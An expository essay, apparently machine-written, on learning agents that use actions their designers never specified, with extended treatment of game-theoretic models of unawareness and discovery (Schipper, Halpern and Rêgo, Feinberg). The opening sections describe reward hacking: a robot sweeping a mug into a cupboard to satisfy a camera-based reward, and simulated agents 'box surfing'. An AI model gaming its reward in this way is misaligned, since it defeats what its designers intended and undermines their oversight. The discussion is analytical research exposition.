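# Learning agents that discover actions outside the specified action space

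## What it means for an action to lie outside the specification

An action space is the set of actions that a designer, or the author of a model, says an agent can take. Researchers in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions by several interacting parties, normally start with a fixed action space and study which of the listed actions an agent should or will choose. So do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. But learners sometimes do things that nobody had listed, or that one party knew about and another did not. Economists have studied this problem since the 1990s as "unawareness", mostly in contracts and strategic games. Machine learning researchers know it mainly through cases in which a trained system did something its designers had not described. The main questions in any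 such case are who lacked the action, how it was discovered, whether behaviour settles down afterwards, and what a designer could have guaranteed beforehand.

The standard model of a single decision maker is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. At each step the agent observes a state s, picks an action from the set A(s), and receives a reward and a new state. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines A(s) as the actions that the agent can execute in state s.

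Suppose a household robot has to put away a mug, an example also used in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Its designer writes down three states (mug on the table, mug in the sink, mug broken) and two actions (carrying slowly and carrying fast). The mug reaches the sink with probability 0.99 if carried slowly and 0.90 if carried fast; otherwise it breaks. The robot's reward is 10 for reaching the sink and −20 for breaking the mug, minus 2 for the time lost on a slow trip. The average reward is 9.9 − 0.2 − 2 = 7.7 for carrying slowly and 9 − 2 = 7 for carrying fast, so the designer expects the robot to carry the mug slowly.

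A reinforcement learner does not start with these numbers. In the *Reinforcement Learning* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, the agent at first knows only the possible states and actions, and has to find out the rest by acting. The robot would try carrying mugs at both speeds, break some, and end up carrying them slowly. Trial and error corrects the numbers but does not change the list of actions.

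Now suppose the arm can also sweep the mug into an open cupboard, and the reward comes from a camera that registers success whenever the table is bare. Sweeping earns a reward of 10 with no delay and no breakage. The designer's calculation was correct for the MDP as written, but that MDP includes neither the sweeping action nor a state in which the mug is in the cupboard.

A game tree is the usual model when several parties make decisions. Each node is a point where a player moves, each branch is an action, and each end of the tree has a payoff for every player. If the owner can choose whether to check the sink after the robot moves, and we ignore breakages, the robot's two actions and the owner's two actions give four ends. Sweeping would add a third branch at the top and two more ends, so a tree that omits this branch also omits everything that follows from it.

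### Three things that people call new

In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, says in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players learn from childhood to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. He recalls that some spectators thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who was watching from the London office, remembers colleagues spending an hour or two trying to work out the purpose of the move.

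Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives Move 37 "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". According to an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, this was AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a player would select the move. The program's model therefore included the move and assigned it a probability. Every Go player's model included it too, since the rules had always allowed a stone on that point, but people had lacked a reason to take it seriously. Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game had the same odds, according to Google DeepMind, and it would be odd to say that he had stepped outside the game.

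Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017, offers a similar case. It would sometimes bet around $10,000 when there were one or two hundred in the pot. Noam Brown, who led the work, says that top players had long ignored such overbets because they associated them with very bad play. The players had therefore thought of the action and dismissed it. Dharna and colleagues take these episodes as evidence that reward-driven learning can produce knowledge that people did not have. That seems right as a claim about the worth of the moves, but the learning did not change the tree of possible games.

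An agent cannot choose an action that is missing from its own model. A robot whose program includes only two ways of carrying will never sweep the mug away, even if its arm could do it. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, models games in which a player may have more actions at a node than she is aware of and can use only those she is aware of. Practicing the known actions longer does not make her aware of the others. She has to discover them another way, such as by accident, by seeing another player use them, or through a search meant to find new actions.

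An action can also be missing from the designer's model while the agent has it and uses it in the ordinary way. The cupboard is an example if the robot learns directly over motor commands. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward by an effective but unintended route, into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is flawed and the agent's behaviour is valid under the scoring rules. In the second, the environment contains glitches, omissions or unintended interactions that let the agent get round the task. Actions the designer never modelled mostly fall in the second group, such as the box "surfing" that simulated hide-and-seek players learned. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the constraints specify the task together. Either a better camera or a closed cupboard, for example, would have solved the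 mug problem.

Formally, a designer is one more party with a model. An employer's or opponent's model can also omit an action, including one that someone else could take. "Unlisted action" will therefore mean any action that an agent can take but that is missing from the specification or from some player's model.

### Primitive and described actions

Whether an action is missing from the specification depends on how the designer defines actions. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) consider both primitive actions, such as muscle twitches and joint torques, and extended courses of action, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. The theory they started from treated extended courses of action as "indivisible and unknown units", and they wanted to examine the steps inside them. "Carry the mug to the sink" likewise describes an extended course of action that the designer has in mind, which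 the robot performs through a long sequence of primitive actions.

Suppose the arm accepts one of ten motor commands ten times a second. Ten seconds of movement then allow 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences, including both ways of carrying the mug and sweeping it into the cupboard. Nothing the robot does through its interface can fall outside an action space defined as the set of motor commands, but almost everything the arm could do falls outside the designer's list of two. Whether the robot "left its action space" therefore depends on which list is meant, and people who disagree about such a case may only be describing its actions at different levels.

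The designer used the list of actions to predict outcomes and attach rewards to them. A designer can't predict outcomes from a catalogue of 10¹⁰⁰ command sequences if nobody has worked out where they lead, so it is a poor defence to say that the cupboard was "in the action space all along". Go is unusual because its primitive moves come with complete rules, and anyone can compute the position that results from each move. Move 37 therefore counts as a surprising choice among listed actions. The level of description still matters a little. If a teacher's repertoire includes shoulder hits only on the third and fourth lines, then Move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line, is missing from the teacher's list of described actions.

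### Unawareness

Unawareness means lacking the idea of something, and so giving it no probability, not even zero. It differs from assigning a low probability, such as AlphaGo's one in ten thousand, which could be used to set the odds of a bet. It also differs from ambiguity, where a person can name the possibilities but has no single probability for each. Someone facing an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions may refuse to bet on either colour, but she knows which colours there are. Someone unaware of a possibility has not thought of a bet on it, so she has nothing to refuse. Asking her about the possibility can't reveal whether she was unaware of it, because the question would give her the idea.

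Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, illustrate this with a person who signs a contract to have a house built without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. (The example comes from Hart, who failed to foresee this for his own house.) The person does not know that the regulations will get in the way, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know it. They also warn against confusing unawareness with ignorance of what a word means. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS because she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known at once that she did not know. An unaware person can still suspect that there is something she has not thought of, as long as she cannot say what it is. This suspicion is awareness of unawareness.

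Economists usually represent ignorance with a state space, a set Ω of complete descriptions of how the world might be. An event E is a subset of Ω, and a person knows E if every state she considers possible lies in E. This framework has trouble representing unawareness. It once seemed enough to define unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that one does not know it, but Dekel and colleagues show the problem with an example about Dr Watson. In state a there is a human intruder and the dog barks; in state b there is an intruding dog and the cat howls; in state c there is no intruder and the night is silent. Watson draws the right conclusion from a noise but none from silence, so in c he considers all three states possible. He then does not know that there is a human intruder, and does not know that he does not know it, so the definition counts him as unaware of a human intruder.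 But applying the definition to this unawareness implies that he is aware of it, and nobody can be aware of precisely which possibility has escaped him.

The general result rests on three conditions, which apply to any event E. First, if a person is unaware of E, she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. Second, she never knows that she is unaware of E. Third, if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. Let U be the event that she is unaware of E. If U holds, she is unaware of U by the third condition, so by the first she does not know that she does not know U. But by the second condition, "she does not know U" is true in every state, so she fails to know something that is true in every state. Standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state, so in those models she cannot be unaware of anything. Dropping this assumption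 does not help much, because if knowing a fact still means knowing what it implies, a person who is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of the world. If the agent has never thought of a possibility, it should be neither true nor false in the states she has in mind. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) generalize the state space in *Interactive Unawareness* to allow for unawareness among several people.

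Two papers dispute the negative result. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) denies that Dekel and colleagues establish their claim, and argues that standard state spaces can represent two of three notions of awareness quite simply. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, objects that unawareness itself violates the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, so the assumption cannot be used to refute the model. He proposes a revised version that changes what a person must know, but the three conditions remain incompatible with the usual assumption. Under either remedy, somebody modelling a missing action should not assume that the unaware party has the analyst's full picture.

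### Surprise, learning and resting points

The economist G. L. S. Shackle made a related complaint about game theory in 1972, in a passage that Schipper quotes. He objected that the theory assumes each player knows everything that can happen, and so leaves out "surprise, the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war". This complaint applies to moves that are not in the game tree, but it would be unfair as a remark about Move 37, since a player in an ordinary game tree can be surprised by a move she thought very unlikely. Schipper replies that games with unawareness can represent novelty. He separates two processes that ordinary speech does not distinguish, which are learning, where a player discards possibilities she had already conceived, and discovery, where she adds possibilities she had not.

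Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution concept in game theory, is better explained by learning than by pure reasoning. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) defines it as a set of strategies in which each player does the best she can given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. Few economists now think that people get there by reasoning alone. *Whither Game Theory?* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2016) gives the example of commuters, who cannot work out every other driver's best route and instead try different roads until no change saves them time. On this view, an equilibrium is a pattern of play in which no player has a reason to change her strategy or beliefs.

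Learning can also settle on mistaken beliefs. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, require only that players' beliefs be correct along the path that play takes. Players may be wrong about moves that never occur, and repeated play will not contradict those beliefs.

Fudenberg and Levine's example is a simplified version of American monetary policy in the 1960s. The Federal Reserve chooses high or low inflation, and a representative consumer sees the choice and responds with high or low unemployment. The Fed gets a payoff of 2 for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation. The consumer gets 1 for low unemployment and nothing for low inflation.

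| Inflation | Unemployment | Fed's payoff | Consumer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 3 | 1 |
| Low | High | 1 | 0 |
| High | Low | 2 | 1 |
| High | High | 0 | 0 |

The consumer always chooses low unemployment, so low inflation would give the Fed a payoff of 3. But suppose the Fed believes that low inflation would bring high unemployment. It then expects a payoff of 1 from low inflation and 2 from high inflation, so it chooses high inflation. It gets the 2 it expected and sees no evidence against its belief. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the Fed is wrong about how the consumer would respond to low inflation. Fudenberg and Levine say the real Fed took four decades to correct its view. They caution that a self-confirming equilibrium may describe the short run better than the long run, since evidence about the untried option may turn up eventually.

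Such errors can survive in games with a sequence of moves, where players don't see how others would have responded to an action they haven't tried. In a game where everyone moves at once and then sees what the others did, each player can work out how any other action of her own would have fared, so she would discover the error. The errors also depend on players knowing little about each other. As Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out, self-confirming equilibrium does not require players to use prior information about opponents' payoffs. A Fed that knew what consumers wanted could have found its error by reasoning, without trying low inflation.

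Learning and discovery can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Fudenberg and Levine also model aircraft hijackings. Passengers who fight get −2, while those who acquiesce get −1 if the hijackers are mild and −3 if they are severe. When all hijackers are mild, acquiescing is best. When the share of mild ones falls to a quarter, acquiescing has an expected payoff of −2.5 and passengers should fight, as those on United Airlines Flight 93 did on September 11, 2001, about half an hour after the hijacking began. The passengers in this model learn, because the severe type is a known possibility that becomes more likely. For a passenger who had never conceived of an airliner as a weapon until that morning, a more accurate game tree would have lacked the severe branch until the telephone calls to the plane added it. The passengers fight in both versions, but only in the first could they have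 planned for a severe hijacking beforehand, because planning for an event requires having thought of it.

The Fed's case was easier because it knew low inflation was an option, and a single trial would have corrected its belief about it. A player who is unaware of an action has no belief about it to correct and cannot plan to try it. If she discovers the action during play, the next game she plays has a different tree. Schipper's notion of equilibrium therefore adds to the usual conditions a requirement that no player discovers that their own view of the game is incomplete.

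## A delegation game in which the agent has an action the principal does not know of

Schipper's simplest example of discovery is a game between a principal, who has a task to get done, and an agent, who can do it for her. The principal moves first. She either does the work herself, which ends the game, or delegates it. If she delegates, the agent takes one of three actions, which we can call left, right and middle. The principal knows about left and right. She has never thought of middle, and she doesn't suspect that she has missed anything. The 2018 version of Schipper's paper gives these payoffs:

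| Course of play | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She does the work herself | 1 | 7 |
| She delegates, he plays left | 10 | 5 |
| She delegates, he plays right | 5 | 6 |
| She delegates, he plays middle | 0 | 10 |

Someone who knew all three actions would expect the agent to play middle, and would advise the principal to do the work herself and take the 1. But the principal knows only of left and right, which would give her 10 and 5. Both are better than 1, so she delegates without needing to predict which he will choose. If she did predict it, she would expect right, which gives him 6 rather than 5. He plays middle and she gets nothing, though neither of them has made a mistake in reasoning.

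### Two trees

Schipper describes this situation with two game trees, following a framework he published with Heifetz and Meier in 2013. The full tree contains all three of the agent's actions, and the smaller tree is a copy without the middle branch. Both are needed because the principal's choice makes sense only in the smaller tree and the agent's only in the full one.

A modified kind of information set links the trees. In an ordinary game, an information set is a group of nodes that a player cannot tell apart when she has to move. For example, a card player who can't see her opponent's hand has an information set with one node for each hand he might hold. An ordinary information set always includes the node where the player actually is, but in a game with unawareness it may not include that node. The principal starts at the top of the full tree, but her information set there consists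 of the top of the smaller tree. Her information set therefore represents both what she knows about the moves so far and which moves she can conceive of.

The agent has a node in each tree. At his node in the full tree, his information set also lies in the full tree, because he is aware of everything, and he knows that the principal has the smaller tree in mind. His node in the smaller tree, where only left and right are available, represents him as the principal imagines him. She has to predict what this imagined agent would do, but her payoff depends on what the real agent does.

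The general framework starts from one tree of all the physically possible moves and adds a family of smaller trees made by removing branches. For any two trees in the family, there is a smallest tree in the family that contains them both. Every ending in a smaller tree is also an ending in the full tree, and players keep at least one action wherever they move. A player's information set at a node must lie in the same tree as the node or in a smaller one, so players can overlook things but can't imagine things that don't exist. They also can't foresee their own discoveries. A player planning her later moves expects to see the game then as she sees it now, even if she is about to learn otherwise. Players forget nothing, so their awareness can only grow.

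Schipper adds information sets at the ends of the game, which the 2013 framework did not have. He assumes that a player at an end knows that the game is over and knows her own payoff. This assumption forces a discovery in the delegation game. After the agent plays middle, the principal's payoff is 0, but her only possible payoffs in the smaller tree are 10, 5 and 1. No information set in the smaller tree is consistent with a payoff of 0, so her information set at this end must lie in the full tree.

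Strategies also need a new interpretation. In an ordinary game, a strategy is a complete plan that a player could write down before the game starts, but the principal can't write down what she would do after discovering middle. Schipper instead treats a strategy as a list of what a player would do for each set of nodes she might consider possible. The principal's choice to delegate in the smaller tree also determines her physical move in the full tree.

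### Predicting the first play

Several economists and computer scientists had already proposed equilibrium concepts for such games. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, begin with a game much like Schipper's. Player A can stop, which gives each player 1, or continue. Player B then chooses between one move that gives A 2 and B 3, and another that gives A 0 and B 2. If both know all the moves, A can continue and B can make the move that is better for both. If A is unaware of that move, A expects to get nothing from continuing and stops. Stopping is rational for A, although it would not be A's best response if A knew what B was going to do.

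Halpern and Rêgo represent such a situation by a collection of games. One is the game as an all-knowing modeler sees it, and the others are games that some player takes to be the real one at some point. A rule specifies, for every point in every game, which game the player moving there has in mind and where in that game she thinks she is. Each player then has a separate "local strategy" for each game she might believe in. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, every local strategy is a best response within its own game. Formally, a collection of local strategies σ* is such an equilibrium if, for every player i, every game Γ′ that i takes to be real at some point, and every alternative local strategy σ,

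EU(i, Γ′; σ*) ≥ EU(i, Γ′; σ* with σ in place of i's local strategy for Γ′),

where EU is i's expected payoff in Γ′.

The delegation game needs three local strategies, one each for the principal in the smaller game, the real agent in the full game, and the imagined agent in the smaller game. In the only equilibrium, the principal delegates, the real agent plays middle, and the imagined agent plays right. A principal who knows about middle has no local strategy, because she never moves after finding out.

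The same method can also model a player's doubts about what others are aware of. Suppose that A and B both know every move in Halpern and Rêgo's game, but A thinks there is a probability p that B is unaware of the better move. If an aware B would make that move, continuing gives A an expected payoff of 2(1 − p), compared with 1 for stopping. A therefore continues if p is below one half and stops if p is above one half, even though B is in fact aware of the move.

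Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has a generalized Nash equilibrium. They build one large ordinary game in which each pair of a player and a perceived game counts as a separate player. At the start, chance picks one of the perceived games, each with positive probability. The Nash equilibria of the large game correspond one to one to the generalized equilibria of the original. They also extend the existence result to players who suspect that they have missed something.

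Halpern and Rêgo defend treating the principal before and after a discovery as different players. While she believes in the smaller game, she doesn't consider it possible that she will ever believe in another, so she can't prepare for the change, and afterward she can't alter what she has already done. At any moment, she can only play well in the game she then perceives.

In *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg 2021), each player similarly responds to what she expects the others to do in the game she thinks they perceive. Feinberg writes down an ordinary game for each viewpoint: how Alice sees the game, how she thinks Bob sees it, how she thinks Bob thinks she sees it, and so on. Anything that Alice thinks Bob has in mind must also be in her own game. In the delegation game, only the modeler's view and the agent's own view include middle, while the principal's view and the agent's view of her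 view leave it out. As before, the solution is that the principal delegates and the agent plays middle.

Under Feinberg's approach, players can do badly even if they all know every available action. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each know all three of the other's actions, but Alice wrongly thinks Bob is unaware of her third. The full game has a single Nash equilibrium, which gives them 2 each. Alice instead plays her third action, hoping for a payoff of 4 against an unsuspecting Bob. Bob anticipates this and plays his best response, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1. A designer who checks only whether each party knows the full list of actions would miss this problem.

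Feinberg shows that his one-shot games can be translated into games of incomplete information, the standard model for players who are unsure about each other, with an unaware player giving the missing action a probability of zero. But the usual equilibrium concept for those games, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, then allows more outcomes than his does. Bayesian Nash equilibrium here corresponds to an extended form of rationalizability, which rules out only the strategies that no rational player would use against rational opponents.

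The strongest argument for these concepts is that many situations happen only once. In another of Feinberg's examples, Alice runs a bakery and has agreed to deliver goods to Bob's coffee shop on Monday. Early that morning, Bob discovers that road work, scheduled for that day only, gives the delivery a 50% chance of failing. Alice has not thought of road work. If Bob says nothing, she sets off, and he has an even chance of getting 2 or −2, for an expected payoff of 0. If he tells her, she can invoke a contract clause on unforeseen events and deliver on Tuesday at the full price, which leaves him with −2. Bob therefore keeps quiet. Alice may well know about the road work by Tuesday, but that doesn't affect the prediction about Monday.

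The delegation game supports the same defence. An analyst who knows all three actions, and that the principal is aware of only two of them, can predict exactly what will happen the first time the game is played. The analyst could predict something else only by assuming that the principal responds to an action she has never thought of.

### Why the predicted play is not a steady state

Schipper accepts the prediction. He made the game trivial on purpose, so that all the solution concepts in the literature would give the same strategies. But he objects to calling the result an equilibrium, because learning could not settle there. After one play of the delegation game, the principal has seen the agent choose middle, so the next time they play she has a different game in mind and will not delegate. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying" because rational play destroys some player's view of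 the game.

He had earlier gone further. In their 2013 paper, he and his co-authors rejected equilibrium for games with unawareness altogether and relied on rationalizability. His later paper restores equilibrium by adding a condition on what players are aware of. A profile of strategies is a self-confirming equilibrium, in his version, if it satisfies three conditions for every player:

- All the player's information sets that occur during play, including the one at the end, lie in the same tree. (This is constant awareness. The tree may be a different one for each player.)
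- At each of those information sets where the player moves, her strategy is the best available to her given her beliefs.
- At the end she is certain that the others used strategies consistent with the end she has reached, and she held the same beliefs throughout.

An information set "occurs" when play reaches it in the full tree. The principal expects play to end after the move right, but the information set that occurs is the one after middle.

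No profile satisfies all three conditions in the delegation game. The principal must delegate, because doing the work herself is irrational in the only tree she is aware of, where delegating gives her at least 5. The agent must then play middle, because it gives him 10 and left and right are both irrational for him. The principal's information set is in the smaller tree at the start and in the full tree at the end, which violates constant awareness.

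Randomizing does not help either, because each player in the delegation game has one action that is strictly better than the rest. In matching pennies, by contrast, one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so the players reach a stable outcome only by tossing the coins.

The agent's choice surprises the principal without violating the condition on beliefs, because Schipper's definition compares a player's beliefs at two information sets only if both lie in the same tree. The principal's opening belief is about an agent with two actions and her closing belief is about one with three, so she has no earlier belief within the full tree for the outcome to contradict. Schipper says that suitable beliefs exist for both players, so constant awareness is the only condition that fails when they play rationally.

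An unlisted action need not prevent a steady state. If the agent had never thought of middle either, the principal could delegate and he could play right every time, for payoffs of 5 and 6, and neither would see anything new. Halpern and Rêgo's opening game also passes Schipper's test. A is unaware of B's better move and stops at once, so B never moves and A never finds out. The two can go on collecting 1 each when they could have had 2 and 3. In that game the generalized Nash equilibrium predicts the first play and every later one. It fails as a long-run prediction only when the predicted play exposes something a player was unaware of.

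The disagreement is therefore partly about what "equilibrium" means. Halpern and Rêgo describe an ordinary Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies that each player would stick to even if she knew the others' strategies. The principal would not stick to delegating if she knew the agent's strategy, so their generalization gives up this property but still requires each player to respond well within the game she perceives. There is some evidence that this is closer to reasoning about a single play than to a settled custom. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, prove that their equilibrium is closely related to rationalizability in games where everyone moves at once and is fully aware. Rationalizability describes what players could conclude by reasoning, without any history of play.

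The distinction matters in practice because economists have used both kinds of concept to study contracts and other applications. Schipper points out that how long we can expect a prediction to hold depends on which interpretation is right. An employer who reads that delegating is an "equilibrium" might reasonably plan to delegate every month, even though the model only supports delegating once.

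### Playing the game again

The second time the principal and the agent meet, the physical moves and payoffs are the same, and only the information sets have changed. The principal's opening information set has moved from the top of the smaller tree to the top of the full tree. The smaller tree stays in the model and describes how the game would look to people who had not thought of middle, but nobody now acts on it.

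The principal can work out that the agent would play middle again if she delegated, which would give her 0. She gets 1 by doing the work herself, so she does that, and the agent gets 7. This play satisfies all three of Schipper's conditions: both players are aware of the full tree throughout, the principal does the best she can given what she expects from the agent, and nothing she sees contradicts that expectation.

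No other steady state is possible. If the principal kept delegating, the agent would keep playing middle, and her beliefs would have to match what she saw. She would then expect 0 from delegating and would stop. This argument doesn't require her to know the agent's payoffs. A principal who thought his first use of middle was a one-off might delegate a few more times, but she would eventually learn otherwise from the results. She can learn this because she is now aware of middle and can form a belief about how often he will play it. Schipper proves that in any finite game, repeated discovery of this kind always leads to some version of the game that has an equilibrium in his sense.

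The discovery leaves the principal worse off than she had expected. She had counted on 5 from each delegation, but she received 0 once and now gets 1. If she could stop the agent from playing middle, she would gain 4 each time by delegating again, while he would lose 1, since he would play right and receive 6 instead of 7. Both would be better off if she paid him between 1 and 4 to give up middle in a binding agreement. But she can propose this only after she has discovered middle, so to protect herself in advance she would need a contract that works against actions she cannot name.

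With Schipper's payoffs, the agent has no reason to delay the principal's discovery. Over three rounds, playing middle at once gives him 10 + 7 + 7 = 24, while playing right twice and then middle gives him 6 + 6 + 10 = 22. But if we change the example so that he gets only 3 when the principal does the work herself, playing middle at once gives him 10 + 3 + 3 = 16, while waiting still gives him 22. An agent who looked ahead would then behave as she expected until the last round. Schipper excludes such calculations by assuming that players are impatient and maximize their payoff within each game separately.

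Feinberg's approach does allow for them. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players meet ten times. Each gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each knows that defecting is possible but thinks the other has not thought of it. Defecting would reveal the option to the other player, and both would then defect for the rest of the game. Each therefore plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, expecting 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. Both carry out this plan and get 18. The last round surprises them because neither could tell from nine rounds of cooperation whether the other knew how to defect.

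## A game in which each player lacks an action, and where discovery stops

The delegation game came to rest with both players aware of everything, but not every game does. Schipper gives a second example in which the principal also has an action that the agent has never thought of. It comes late in the game. If she delegates and the agent plays left, she can finish the job in the usual way or do something further with it, which we can call extending it. Extending is better for her than the usual finish, and it gives the agent more than he can get in any other way. To trace the play with numbers, we can keep the payoffs of the first game and suppose that extending gives each player 12. (The 12s are illustrative.)

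| Course of play | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff | Who is unaware of it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does the work herself | 1 | 7 | Nobody |
| She delegates, he plays left, she finishes as usual | 10 | 5 | Nobody |
| She delegates, he plays left, she extends | 12 | 12 | The agent |
| She delegates, he plays right | 5 | 6 | Nobody |
| She delegates, he plays middle | 0 | 10 | The principal |

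The model now needs four trees. The full tree contains every action, the principal's tree lacks middle, the agent's tree lacks extending, and the fourth tree lacks both. Each player believes that the other has the fourth tree in mind. The principal knows that the agent has not thought of extending, and she can't suppose that he has thought of middle because she has not thought of it herself. The agent reasons about her in the same way.

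In the first round, the principal expects the agent to compare 5 for left with 6 for right and play right, which would give her 5. If he played left, she would extend and get 12. Both are better than the 1 she would get by not delegating, so she delegates. The agent also sees 10 for middle, so he plays middle. She gets 0 and discovers middle, as before. He gets the 10 he expected and discovers nothing.

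In the second round, the principal is aware of the full tree and knows that the agent is not. The agent still thinks left is worth 5 to him, so he would play middle again and leave the principal with 0. She therefore does the work herself, for payoffs of 1 and 7. This doesn't surprise the agent, because he knows that she has now seen middle. Every later round goes the same way. Only the principal knows that each round she gets 11 less than she could and the agent gets 5 less.

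The agent revealed his hidden action because, given what he knew, it was worth using. The principal's hidden action can be used only after the agent plays left, and the agent would play left only if he already knew about that action. Schipper suspects that in most real situations, people likewise settle into a pattern that never shows them how their views differ.

The game contains no move that lets the principal tell him, although that is the obvious remedy and she has every reason to do it. Sasaki's *Knowledge Transfer as a Rational Choice* studies what a player who knows more about a game can pass on to a less informed player before they play. The principal is in that position from the second round onward. In other games, nobody has a reason to reveal the missing action. For example, if no sensible player would use it, players can remain unaware of it indefinitely.

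### Mistakes can lead to a different resting point

Suppose the agent plays left by mistake in the first round, when he believes it will get him 5 instead of 10. The principal extends the job, both get 12, and he discovers extending. In the next round she delegates and expects him to play left, which he now does deliberately because 12 is better than 10. They can repeat this forever without her discovering middle.

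If he later slips and plays middle, she gets 0 and discovers it. Both are then aware of everything, but she can keep delegating because he still prefers left.

| Play before things settle | Who knows of middle | Who knows of extending | Payoffs afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational throughout | Both | Principal only | 1, 7 |
| Agent plays left by mistake in round 1 | Agent only | Both | 12, 12 |
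| The same, then middle by mistake later | Both | Both | 12, 12 |

The first mistake makes both players permanently better off. Once rational play has led them to payoffs of 1 and 7, they can leave that outcome only if both make a mistake in the same round. She has to delegate against her own interest, and he has to play left against what he believes is his own interest.

To predict which of these resting points the players will reach, Schipper assumes that they use only rationalizable strategies in each game. A player who faces a new game can still reason about what the others would sensibly do in it. But he says it would be absurd to have players choose the best plan for the whole sequence of games, since they would need to be aware of everything in it and would have nothing left to discover. The first step in finding the rationalizable strategies is to delete every strategy that is not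 a best choice under any belief. Then, whenever surviving strategies could explain what a player has seen so far, she must explain it by those strategies. This may make further strategies irrational, and the deletion continues until no more strategies can be removed.

The agent needs very little of this reasoning in the first round, because middle gives him more than left or right whatever he expects of the principal. Schipper also considers a weaker rule, under which players are rational but need not think that others are. This rule allows more resting points in general, but in this example the players' views would end up the same under either rule, because an agent who does not know of extending would still never play left.

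The assumption is less suitable for a learner that explores by trial and error, because such a learner sometimes tries actions that look inferior. An agent that occasionally tried left would discover extending the first time he did so after the principal delegated.

### How one game turns into the next

The full tree and the family of smaller trees stay the same from one round to the next, and only the information sets change. Schipper defines the "discovered version" of a game as the game the players face after playing the original in a particular way.

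For each player i, he takes all the information sets that occurred during play, including the one at the end, and finds the smallest tree in the family that contains all the trees in which they lay. Call it Tᵢ. The principal began in the tree without middle and finished in the full tree, so her Tᵢ is the full tree. The agent's information sets all lay in the tree without extending, so that is his. Schipper then redraws player i's information sets as follows:

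- Wherever the player had a tree poorer than Tᵢ in mind at a node of Tᵢ or of a richer tree, her information set moves up into Tᵢ. If hᵢ(n) was her old information set at node n, her new one is {n′ in Tᵢ : hᵢ(n′) = hᵢ(n)}, which means all the nodes in Tᵢ that used to put her in the same state of mind.
- In trees poorer than Tᵢ, her information sets now lie in those trees themselves. She needs these trees to think about someone less aware than she is, and about how that person pictures her.
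- Information sets in trees that Tᵢ does not contain stay as they were, because play has revealed nothing about them.

The formula in the first rule keeps discovery separate from information about past moves. Suppose a principal has to move without seeing whether the agent played left or right. After she discovers middle, she knows that he has another action, but when her turn comes she still can't tell whether he played left or right.

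Schipper proves (Proposition 1) that the discovered version is unique and is a game with unawareness. It preserves what players could observe about earlier moves, and it never leaves a player less aware than before. It depends only on the moves the players actually made, so two plans that differ only at points that play never reached lead to the same next game.

He then treats every game that can be built on the same full tree as one state of a larger "discovery supergame". This is a kind of stochastic game, in which the current state and the players' choices determine the chances of moving to each other state. Here the chances are all 0 or 1. If the players use the strategies s in game Γ, then

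τ(Γ′ | Γ, s) = 1 if Γ′ is the discovered version of Γ given s, and 0 otherwise.

A discovery process consists of the supergame and a rule for each player that specifies how she plays each game she might face. The rule may mix several strategies to represent the analyst's uncertainty about what she will do. It depends on the current game but not on how the players reached it. The supergame is the analyst's tool, and the players need not be aware of it.

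A game is self-confirming if the process never leaves it, so whether a game is self-confirming depends on the rule of play. The game that follows the agent's first mistake is self-confirming if he plays rationally from then on, but not if he might make another mistake and play middle.

By Proposition 2, every discovery process leads to a self-confirming game. The full tree is finite, so there are finitely many games, and a process that kept changing forever would have to return to a game it had left. But it leaves a game only when some player becomes more aware, and players never become less aware, so it can't return. In the extended delegation game, each player lacks one action, so the game can change at most twice. This limits the number of discoveries but not the time they take. If the agent plays left by mistake in one round out of a thousand, he may take a long time to discover extending.

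Proposition 3 adds the assumption about rationalizable play. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper showed in a 2013 paper that every player in a finite game with unawareness has at least one rationalizable strategy. An analyst can therefore write a rule that prescribes rationalizable strategies in every game, and by Proposition 2 the resulting discovery process also stops.

### A steady state always exists

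By Theorem 1, every finite game with unawareness has a discovery process in rationalizable strategies that leads to a self-confirming game, and this game has a self-confirming equilibrium in which players use only rationalizable strategies.

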